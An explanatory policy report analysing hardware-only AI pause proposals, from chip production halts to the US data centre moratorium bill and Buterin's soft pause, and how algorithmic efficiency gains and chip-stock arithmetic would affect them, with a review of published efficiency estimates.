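# Algorithmic efficiency gains under a hardware-only AI pause

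## What a hardware-only pause would stop and what it would leave alone

A hardware-only AI pause would stop the supply or installation of AI chips but would not limit research or the use of existing chips. It appeals to people who want to slow AI because few companies can make the most advanced chips, and their factories are hard to hide. The main objection is that researchers find ways to train and run AI with less computation every year, so AI could keep improving on existing chips.

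Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects to American limits on chip sales to China on the grounds that developers increasingly improve their models through better algorithms and designs. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which produced highly competitive models despite the limits. DeepSeek is limited evidence about a worldwide freeze, in which nobody's supply of chips would grow, because it was short of chips while other companies had plenty, and it could learn from what they built.

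### Training, inference and efficiency

A current AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers until the outputs are good. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. Both require huge amounts of simple arithmetic, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. As a rule of thumb, training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for every word or piece of a word in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion such pieces would therefore take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

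A single top-end chip would take centuries to do that much arithmetic, so developers join thousands of chips together. OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on 25,000 Nvidia chips that cost about $10,000 each, according to *Building the Pause Button*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI. At that price, the chips cost about $250 million in total.

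Halting chip production would cut the yearly flow of new AI chips to zero but would not remove the chip stock, meaning the AI chips already made and working. Training does not use chips up, so developers can keep using the same chips for new runs until the chips fail or their owners retire them.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of computation yields. A courier firm that may not buy more vans can still plan better routes, so that ten vans may deliver what fifteen did before. AI developers make similar improvements all the time by changing a model's design, its training data or the software that runs the chips. PauseAI's guide gives the example of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which allowed far more capable models at much lower cost. The guide's other example, ALBERT, is weaker. This language model has an eighteenth of the parameters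 of its predecessor BERT, but it reuses the same parameters in layer after layer. That saves a lot of memory but much less arithmetic, which is what FLOP measure.

Effective compute puts the two quantities together:

effective compute = physical computation × algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year

Suppose a laboratory can spend 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run in the base year, when efficiency is defined as 1. If its researchers later need only a quarter of the computation for the same result, efficiency is 4, and the same chips running for the same time provide an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip freeze limits physical compute but not efficiency. Multiplying the two is a simplification because it treats better methods and more chips as interchangeable, while some methods help only in very large runs. The dispute is about how fast efficiency can rise once physical compute stops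 growing.

### Catching up and moving ahead

"AI gets more efficient every year" can mean two different things, and arguments about pauses often mix them up.

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a capability that some model already has. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory trains the best available model with 10²⁶ FLOP, and a year later another developer matches it with 10²⁵. Catch-up progress over that year is tenfold. Frontier progress is the yearly gain in what the best methods achieve at the largest available amount of computation. Measuring it in this example would require training a model with the new methods and the full 10²⁶ FLOP, then comparing it with the original. The tenfold figure doesn't show how large that gain would be. Unlike the leader, the follower knows that the capability is achievable and can train its model on the leader's outputs.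 Some techniques also help small models more than large ones.

If chip supply were frozen, catch-up progress would determine how many people could eventually build something as capable as the best model at the time of the freeze, while frontier progress would determine whether the best model kept improving. A pause could be much better at limiting one kind of progress than the other.

### Stopping the factories

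The first argument for acting on chips is that few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits, with optics from the German company Zeiss. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips, according to PauseAI. Before ChatGPT was released, *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea* (Yglesias, 2022) had already presented an obscure Dutch manufacturer as a possible key to regulating AI.

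In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, software executive Itay Knaan Harpaz (2026) proposes the plainest version of a fabrication pause, a full halt to the production and sale of new AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) bound for data centres that train models. Governments would enforce it through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chip factories. Existing chips would keep running. He estimates that the pause would cost trillions of dollars and thinks it would be worth it.

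Knaan Harpaz's reasons depend heavily on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. These trail the best closed models by three to fifteen months, depending on the measure. Removing their safety training is cheap. Researchers did it to Meta's Llama 3 70B in under an hour for less than $2.50. So even if a laboratory makes its own model safe, an unprotected equivalent soon follows. Harpaz sees no way to prevent this by controlling software, since ideas and code spread freely. He also doubts that governments could control how people use their chips, because a data centre is easy to hide. A leading-edge chip factory is much harder to hide, since it costs more than $20 billion and takes years to build.

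He argues that the halt would cap the size of training runs, and he expects the most dangerous capabilities to come from runs much larger than current ones. He also argues that it would constrain open projects, which need to buy chips, more than laboratories that already own large clusters, and that it would give governments something to bargain with. He does not claim that it would stop everything. If improvements piled up during the halt, he says, governments could lift it in small steps so that the improvements would not all take effect at once.

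He concedes that a production halt "becomes irrelevant" if better methods let people train dangerous models on ordinary hardware. He adds that a halt could also fail because models may get smarter by computing for longer over each answer, which needs no larger training cluster. He thinks hardware is the binding constraint for now, but he doesn't estimate how long that would last under a freeze. Catch-up progress is a particular problem for him because he worries most about open models. The freeze would keep new chips from open developers, but each year they would need fewer chips to match the models that first alarmed him.

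A fabrication pause that relied on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines alone would also leave Chinese production running. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) report in *The Lithography Loophole* that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with older deep ultraviolet machines. They expect China's several hundred such machines to be capable of printing millions of high-end chip dies in 2026. ASML's monopoly on EUV may also be at risk. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* covers an allegation by the Trump administration that the Dutch know-how has reached China. A fabrication pause therefore needs China's consent. Knaan Harpaz thinks consent is possible, partly because a mutual freeze would suit the side that is behind in chips.

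### Limiting the machines that make the chips

Some writers would restrict the machines used to make chips. In the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in 2026 for much wider limits on ASML's exports. According to Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, they would allow sales of the most advanced machines only to buyers that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. A second opinion piece calls for an EU ban on exports of ASML's machines to force a pause. In AInauten's *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders*, a news aggregator summarises that piece with a warning that a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States.

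Van Gerven, who edits the Dutch trade magazine *Bits&Chips*, shares Maheshwari and Barten's concerns but rejects their remedy. He argues that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI.

Of all the proposals here, stopping the sale of new lithography machines would take longest to affect how much computation AI developers have. Factories can keep printing chips with the machines they already have, so the stock of chips would keep rising even as chip-making capacity grew more slowly.

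### Taking computation away

Two proposals reach past the supply of new chips to the chips people already have.

The AI researcher David Krueger wants governments to dismantle the compute supply chain by closing the factories that make advanced AI chips and getting rid of existing chips. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back stray chips, perhaps at well above their price, under an international agreement that lets countries check on one another. Krueger presents this as a way to avoid choosing between mass surveillance and letting anyone build dangerous AI. He accepts that some chips would escape the search, and that the plan gets weaker the longer governments wait, as the stock of chips grows and open models improve. Because the plan shrinks that stock, it answers the efficiency objection far better than a halt in production does, but it also requires vastly more of governments.

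Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a temporary version. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* reports that he wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to buy time to prepare. One mechanism would put a trusted chip in all industrial-scale AI hardware, which would then need up to three signatures each week from major international bodies to keep running. The signatures would not be specific to any device, so authorising one machine would in practice mean authorising all of them.

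If a pause left a tenth of current computation available, efficiency would have to rise tenfold to restore the starting level of effective compute, or a hundredfold if only a hundredth were left. Knaan Harpaz's plan halts production without removing existing computation, so any efficiency gain would raise effective compute above the starting level. Buterin's switch works only on hardware fitted with it, so it would not affect chips sold before it was introduced.

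### The American moratorium bill

The proposal with the most political weight concerns data center buildings. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) gives the aims as slowing AI development so that democracy can catch up, and stopping a global race.

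The Senate text bars anyone from starting or continuing "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centres. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The moratorium ends only when Congress passes laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly terminate it. Those laws must require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers and keep new data centres from raising electricity bills. From the day of enactment, the bill also bars exports of chips for large-scale AI use to any country without comparable laws, and this ban would continue after the moratorium ended. The United States has no such laws itself, so few countries, if any, would qualify for exports at first.

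The bill does not stop factories from making chips, and it does not limit research or the use of data centres that already run. It bans "upgrading" data centres but does not define the word. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) describes a ban on the "expansion" of existing centres. If upgrading means only expansion, an operator could replace old chips with faster ones in the same building, and American computing power would keep growing. But the bill's definition of a data centre includes equipment and server racks, which suggests that swapping chips would count as upgrading. A court or an agency would have to decide which reading applies.

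The bill's prospects were low in the spring and have improved since. In March, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (PBS, 2026), an Associated Press report, called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. On 1 July, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration as the House Energy and Commerce Committee prepared to vote on data centre energy legislation, even though the committee's top Democrat, Frank Pallone, had called for one.

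Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On 17 November a group of House Democrats and newly elected members urged passage of the bill (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). The group included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what reaches the House floor. Josh Hawley of Missouri had become the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium on 11 November (Merino, *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*, 2026).

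Hawley and Sanders want different things, however. In Merino's report, reprinted on VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley* page, a spokesperson says Hawley's moratorium would last until Congress guarantees "no rate increases". A law on electricity prices would satisfy him without slowing AI. Most of the complaints at the House Democrats' event were also about energy costs, pollution and strain on the grid. Matt Hasan, an economist interviewed in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), distinguishes a coalition that demands accountability from one that is ready to halt construction nationally. As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. It lapses when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. They would then need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration favours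 building more data centres.

Knaan Harpaz's moratorium, the ASML limits and the American bill are hardware-only pauses, although they act at different points in the supply chain. Krueger's and Buterin's proposals go further by removing chips or switching them off. None of the five would limit AI research in general, unlike a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit.

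| Proposal | New chips | Existing chips | Use of chips | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knaan Harpaz's moratorium | Production and sale for AI data centres stop | Stay | No limit | No limit |
| Maheshwari and Barten's ASML limits | Still made; factory capacity grows more slowly | Stay | No limit | No general limit |
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Still made; no installation in new or upgraded American data centres, and few exports | Stay | No limit | No limit |
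| Krueger's dismantling plan | Production stops | Governments remove them | Falls as chips disappear | No general limit |
| Buterin's soft pause | Still made, with a built-in switch | Stay | Falls by 90–99% for one or two years | No limit |

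## The arithmetic of a fixed chip stock

The amount of effective compute that a developer can put into one training run is the product of six factors:

effective compute of a run = working chips × speed per chip × utilisation × share of chips given to the run × duration × algorithmic efficiency

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that ends up as useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for memory, for data from other chips or for repairs. Denain and Wu (2026) assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training on Nvidia's H800 chip when they estimated training costs in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

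Analysts usually count AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their computing speed. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI gave a tenth of its chips to one run for 100 days at 25% utilisation (all three numbers are made up for illustration), the run would use about 7.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

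| Factor | Value in the example | After chip factories stop |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips | 1.74 million H100-equivalents | Rises while owners install delivered chips, then falls as chips fail |
| Speed per chip | 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | Fixed |
| Utilisation | 25% | Free to rise, but never above 100% |
| Share given to the run | 10% | Free to rise, but never above 100% |
| Duration | 100 days | Free to rise |
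| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | Free to rise |

A fabrication pause therefore affects only the first two factors. Of the other four, only algorithmic efficiency could keep multiplying year after year. Better utilisation could give OpenAI at most a fourfold gain in this example, and much less in practice.

### How many chips would be left

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Growth has since slowed a little. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a 2.6-fold rise in computing capacity over the latest year. At that pace, the stock would reach around 50 million by the end of 2026. Sales figures suggest a similar total. About 13 million H100-equivalents were new in 2025, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter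 has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

At these rates, delaying a freeze by one year would make the frozen chip stock 2.6 times as large.

The stock grows because factories make more chips and because each new generation is faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025 to support a scenario about the near future of AI, predicted that the number of chips would grow by a factor of 1.65 a year and their speed by 1.35, for combined growth of about 2.25 times a year. That total has turned out too low, but the split is still useful. Stopping the factories would end both kinds of growth. Limiting only the sale of new lithography machines would mainly slow growth in the number of chips, since designers could keep improving the chips that existing factories make.

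H100-equivalents also understate how much growth in inference capacity a freeze would prevent. They measure rated arithmetic speed, but inference speed depends heavily on memory and the links between chips, which have improved faster. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Not all of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has no direct count, so it estimates the number running from installation times. If chips take three months to get from sale to use, about 16 million were running; if they take six, about 12 million were. If production had stopped then, installing the backlog would still have increased the working stock by between a quarter and two thirds over the following months. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about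 three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, which suggests the backlog was nearer the smaller estimate. But Nvidia may book a sale before the cloud company has the chips, so the full delay from sale to use could be longer.

The form of the pause affects what happens to the backlog of uninstalled chips. A halt in production would let owners install everything already delivered. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would keep those chips out of new American data centres and bar most exports, so many of them could not be installed anywhere.

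A freeze would also preserve the current distribution of chips among countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. By agreeing to a mutual freeze, China would accept staying behind by about seven to one and give up the chance to close the gap with its own factories, although Knaan Harpaz expects such a freeze to appeal to the side that is behind in chips.

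### Moving chips into one run

Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, use a small part of a developer's computation. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that 9.6% of it went to final runs. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, they estimate 12.3% and 22.6%. Three companies are a small sample and the estimates have wide error margins, but the estimated share is below a quarter at all three.

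Inference takes another large part of computing capacity. OpenAI split its computation roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and development that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's analysis of press reports.

If OpenAI's 2024 ratio still held in 2025, its final training runs used about 5% of its total computing. If the company stopped all experiments during a freeze and gave a full year of its research computing to one run, that run would get about ten times as much computation as a year's final runs now get combined. If OpenAI also stopped serving customers and gave that computing to the run, it would get about twenty times as much.

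The computation used in the largest training runs has been growing four to five times a year, although Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. If developers could give their largest runs a tenfold larger share of the existing chips, those runs could keep growing at that pace for about a year and a half after chip production stopped. Epoch AI has similarly argued that if investment slowed, developers could keep expanding their training runs fivefold a year for one or two more years by giving them a larger share of a stock that grew more slowly.

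But a developer can do this only once. Inference brings in the revenue that pays for the chips, and researchers find better methods by running experiments. A company that put all its chips into one enormous training run would lose that revenue and much of its efficiency growth.

Companies could raise the ceiling by pooling their chips, or governments could make them do it. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates for the five developers with the most computation were:

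| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

Together they had about 6.1 million chips, or 3.5 times OpenAI's total. That was probably less than half of the chips running worldwide. Much of the rest served smaller developers and systems such as those that choose posts for social media feeds.

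These chips are spread across multiple sites, so a run that has to stay within one site can use only some of them. The largest AI data centre had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A fabrication pause would not necessarily end that growth, because owners could still move existing chips into larger data centres. They could also try to connect several sites over a network.

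A training run has no fixed maximum length, but a developer that settles on its chips and methods on the first day misses every improvement that arrives during the run. Suppose that chips and methods together improve by a factor *g* each year and that the developer needs a model by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more computing time but worse chips and methods. The best run length is 1/ln(*g*) years, or about 4.4 months when *g* is 15. If a freeze left only the methods improving, by a factor of 3 each year, the best length would rise to about 11 months. The longer runs would recover some of the computation lost to the freeze.

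A hardware-only pause leaves these choices to the chips' owners. To cap the size of runs as well, governments would have to check what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a form of accounting in which data centres log their chips' work and show that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. They count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties. With each improvement, fewer unexplained chip-hours could hide a dangerous run.

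### How much growth would remain

The examples below all assume that algorithmic efficiency would keep growing at its old rate without new chips. This assumption favors the objection, because researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a freeze would stop their supply of compute for experiments from growing.

Suppose the physical computation used in the largest runs grows by a factor of 5 each year and efficiency grows by a factor of 3. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 15 each year. If the chip stock is frozen, effective compute grows by a factor of 3 each year, ignoring the one-off reserves.

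Growth in effective compute multiplies, so counting doublings is a better way to compare fifteenfold and threefold annual growth than dividing 3 by 15. Fifteenfold growth is about 3.9 doublings a year and threefold growth is about 1.6, so roughly 40% of the growth would remain, rather than one fifth. Developers would need about two and a half years to make the gains in effective compute that they used to make in one.

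A growth rate of five times a year is near the top of the measured range, and training runs cannot outgrow the chip stock forever. Once developers have used up their spare capacity, their runs can grow only about as fast as the stock, which has lately grown by a factor of 2.6 a year. The table shows both rates, along with the effect of an efficiency rate of 16 times a year, which is closer to some recent estimates of catch-up progress.

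| Physical growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | Total before the freeze | Total after | Doublings that remain | Time to make one former year's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 3× | 41% | 2.5 years |
| 2.6× | 3× | 7.8× | 3× | 53% | 1.9 years |
| 5× | 16× | 80× | 16× | 63% | 1.6 years |
| 2.6× | 16× | 42× | 16× | 74% | 1.3 years |

Because 16 is a catch-up rate, the last two rows don't describe the best models. If they did, they would be alarming for supporters of a freeze. A table for the best models would have to use a frontier rate, which is harder to measure.

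Even at the slower rate of 3x per year, the same chips would provide 81 times their original effective compute after four years.

### Recovering from a cut

Proposals that remove chips or switch them off start from a lower level. The time that efficiency needs to make up for the cut is:

years to recover = ln(1 ÷ fraction of compute left) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency growth)

| Cut in compute | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 16× a year |
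|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 1.7 years |

These figures are also illustrative. Recovering from a 99% cut takes only twice as long as recovering from a 90% cut, because efficiency gains multiply. At the slower rate, Buterin's soft pause of one or two years would keep effective compute below its starting level throughout, though only barely by the end of a two-year pause with a 90% cut. At the faster rate, efficiency gains would offset a 90% cut within the first year.

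The faster rate deserves more weight after a cut than under a freeze, because regaining the level of the old best model is catch-up progress. Once developers pass that level, further gains are frontier progress. After a deep cut, developers might therefore regain the old level quickly and then advance more slowly.

The cut also still matters after effective compute recovers. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute returns to its pre-pause level 2.1 years after a 90% cut. Without the pause, it would have grown nearly 300-fold by then, assuming 15-fold growth each year. Ending the pause abruptly creates a different problem. If all the computation comes back at once after two years, it benefits from two years of better methods, and effective compute jumps to nine times its pre-pause level. Knaan Harpaz's suggestion of lifting restrictions in small steps would make sense here as well.

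### Chips that wear out

A frozen chip stock would eventually shrink. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an AI chip at three to six years, though exact figures are controversial. Its *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals because new chips, which a freeze would stop, have so far vastly outnumbered them.

The losses would come late because the stock is so young. If it has been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, more than 60% of the chips are under a year old when the freeze begins. Suppose for simplicity that every chip lasts exactly six years. Only about 5% of the stock would be gone after three years, 15% after four, 38% after five and all of it after six. If every chip lasted exactly three years, 10% would be gone after one year, 35% after two and all of it after three. Real chips fail at different ages, so the decline would be smoother. Owners would probably also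 keep chips longer than they do now, because a freeze would stop them from replacing working chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity.

For the third illustration, suppose that 20% of the remaining chips fail each year while efficiency triples. Effective compute is then multiplied by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 each year. After five years, about a third of the chips still work, and they provide about 80 times the original effective compute. At that rate of progress, effective compute would fall only if more than two thirds of the remaining chips failed each year.

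The result depends far more on efficiency than on the failure rate. With the same 20% loss, efficiency has to grow by 25% a year to keep effective compute level. If its growth dropped to 10%, effective compute would shrink by 12% a year, and the freeze would become more restrictive the longer it lasted.

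## Estimates of training efficiency from released models

The tables in the previous section are based on the assumption that efficiency grows by a factor of 3 or 16 each year. Both figures come from statistics on released models, and the same statistics are consistent with much lower and much higher growth rates.

A newer model usually beats an older one both because its developer used more computation and because methods had improved. To separate the two, researchers collect many models, record each one's test score, training computation and release date, and fit a formula in which the score rises with computation and with time. Suppose the fit shows that ten times more computation adds 10 points on some test, and that models with equal computation gain 5 points a year. A year of better methods is then worth half of a tenfold increase:

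efficiency growth per year = 10^(points gained per year at equal computation ÷ points gained per tenfold computation) = 10^(5 ÷ 10) ≈ 3.2

A developer could therefore match last year's score with a bit less than a third of the computation. This estimate depends heavily on how many points ten times more computation adds. If it adds only 5, the same yearly gain is worth a factor of 10 instead of 3.2.

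### The eight-month halving

Much of the later work starts from an estimate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) published in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. Their preferred formula is:

prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective training text)^β

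The effective number of parameters and the effective amount of training text are the real amounts, each multiplied by its own factor that grows exponentially with the release date. The exponents α and β set how quickly the error shrinks as models and datasets get bigger. Since training computation is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens of training text, multiplying the two growth factors gives the growth in efficiency.

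The fit implies that the computation needed for a given level of accuracy halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval assumes that the formula is right. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. The ten that best predicted the performance of models left out of the fit give a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a range of 1.5 to 17.6 months. That range means efficiency grows by a factor of between 1.6 and 256 a year.

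The central trend implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. The dataset contains no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. In its summary of the study, Epoch AI warns against using the trend to predict what a small training budget can achieve. Physical computation grew about a million-fold over the same years, so it contributed more than better methods did.

The study covers only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) still pools the study's estimate with three others.

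### Estimates from newer models

Most tests become too easy within a year or two, which makes it hard to compare models over longer periods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on that scale and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, at 2.65. They then used a simple formula:

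capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of more computation and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each generation in several sizes with the same recipe, so differences within a generation should come from computation alone. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

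Comparing models within one generation improves on the 2024 method, which had to separate the effect of computation from that of date when both were rising together. But the estimate of *k* is based on twelve models. Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Following the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones raises the central estimate to 9.

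Ho, Denain and colleagues also estimated *k* from every model with known computation, which gives an efficiency gain of only 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. They expect this to be too low because models with more computation tend to be newer and use better methods, so the fit attributes some of the benefit of the methods to computation.

The highest of the well-known figures comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) measures catch-up progress using scores from an index of ten benchmarks by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each of several score levels, it finds the models that reached the level with less training computation than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The slope shows how fast the training computation needed to reach that level fell. This method doesn't require fitting a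 formula for the effect of computation.

For models from 2023 to 2025, the median slope is 16 times a year. An average that gives more weight to the levels Scher trusts most is 57 times a year, which the title rounds to 60. Scher treats both numbers with caution and forecasts 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is from February 2026. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviews the evidence and guesses that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all of training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work through September 2026, contains no newer estimate of training efficiency.

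| Estimate | Models | What it tracks | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 231, from 2012–2023 | Next-word prediction after pre-training | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | 179, with 12 used to find *k* | Most capable models on 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher (2025) | Released 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each score level | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (forecast) |
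| Epoch AI (2026) | Review of earlier estimates | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from post-training, because Scher's scores include its benefits while the computation figures mostly cover pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on two science and mathematics benchmarks.

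Some of that gain moves computation from training to inference. As a check on the trend, Scher compared two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer one came out seven and a half months later and beat the older one with an eleventh of the training computation, which is equivalent to training efficiency improving about 46-fold per year. But it generated about seven times as much text to answer the same test questions. Under a freeze, the same fixed stock of chips would have to generate that extra text.

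The choice of models also affects the estimates. Scher's lines pass only through record holders, so one unusual model or one wrong estimate of computation can set the trend. At one score level, the line falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues ran a similar calculation as a check on their main result and got gains ranging from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of 10. They point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times.

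*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. With a spread that wide, the least computation known to reach a given level of performance will keep falling partly because developers release more models, much as the fastest time in a race tends to improve when more people enter.

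Mertens and colleagues also estimated the efficiency gain shared by all developers, using MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult knowledge questions. This gain was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. But the computation needed for a fairly low score of 15% (after correcting for lucky guesses) fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. The same data can therefore yield a modest rate or an enormous one, depending on whether the researcher tracks the whole field or only the model that reaches a low score with the least computation.

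At the other extreme, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, found almost no gain on most of their tests. They used models from one period to estimate the score that 98% of open models stay below at a given amount of pre-training computation, then checked whether that boundary held in the next period. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, it barely moved. The boundaries also held for most of another 2,400 models, some released as late as March 2026. The main exception was hard competition mathematics, where later models kept beating the old boundary, mostly at high levels of computation.

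That is hard to reconcile with a 16-fold gain per year on any general measure of capability. But the test would miss a lot because it ignores the top 2% of models, where a record-breaking model would be. It also counts a boundary as stable if the share of later models above it is within two percentage points of the expected 2%, so that share could double without counting as a shift.

Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, raises the measured rates further because the statistics usually include only the small model's training computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training computation. Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the 50-fold drop on MMLU-Pro, was also distilled. Nvidia made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining the smaller version on the original's outputs.

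Removing distilled models from the data is difficult because developers often do not say how they trained a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues left out the ones they knew of, but including them lowered the estimate only from 6 to 5 times a year. There is a good case for including distilled models when estimating catch-up progress, because followers can learn from existing models and a freeze on chips would not take those models away. Distillation is much less help to a developer who already has the best model, because there is no better model to learn from.

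Better data probably explains more of the progress than the word "algorithmic" implies. The 2024 study cannot show whether later models learned more from the same text or had better text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, strongly favours the second explanation. Millidge thinks the older Llama 2 would probably beat the newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008 and the history of internet spam. Nobody tests for those things, so developers have replaced such text with material closer to what is tested. The two biggest data-labelling companies each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories as far as Millidge can tell.

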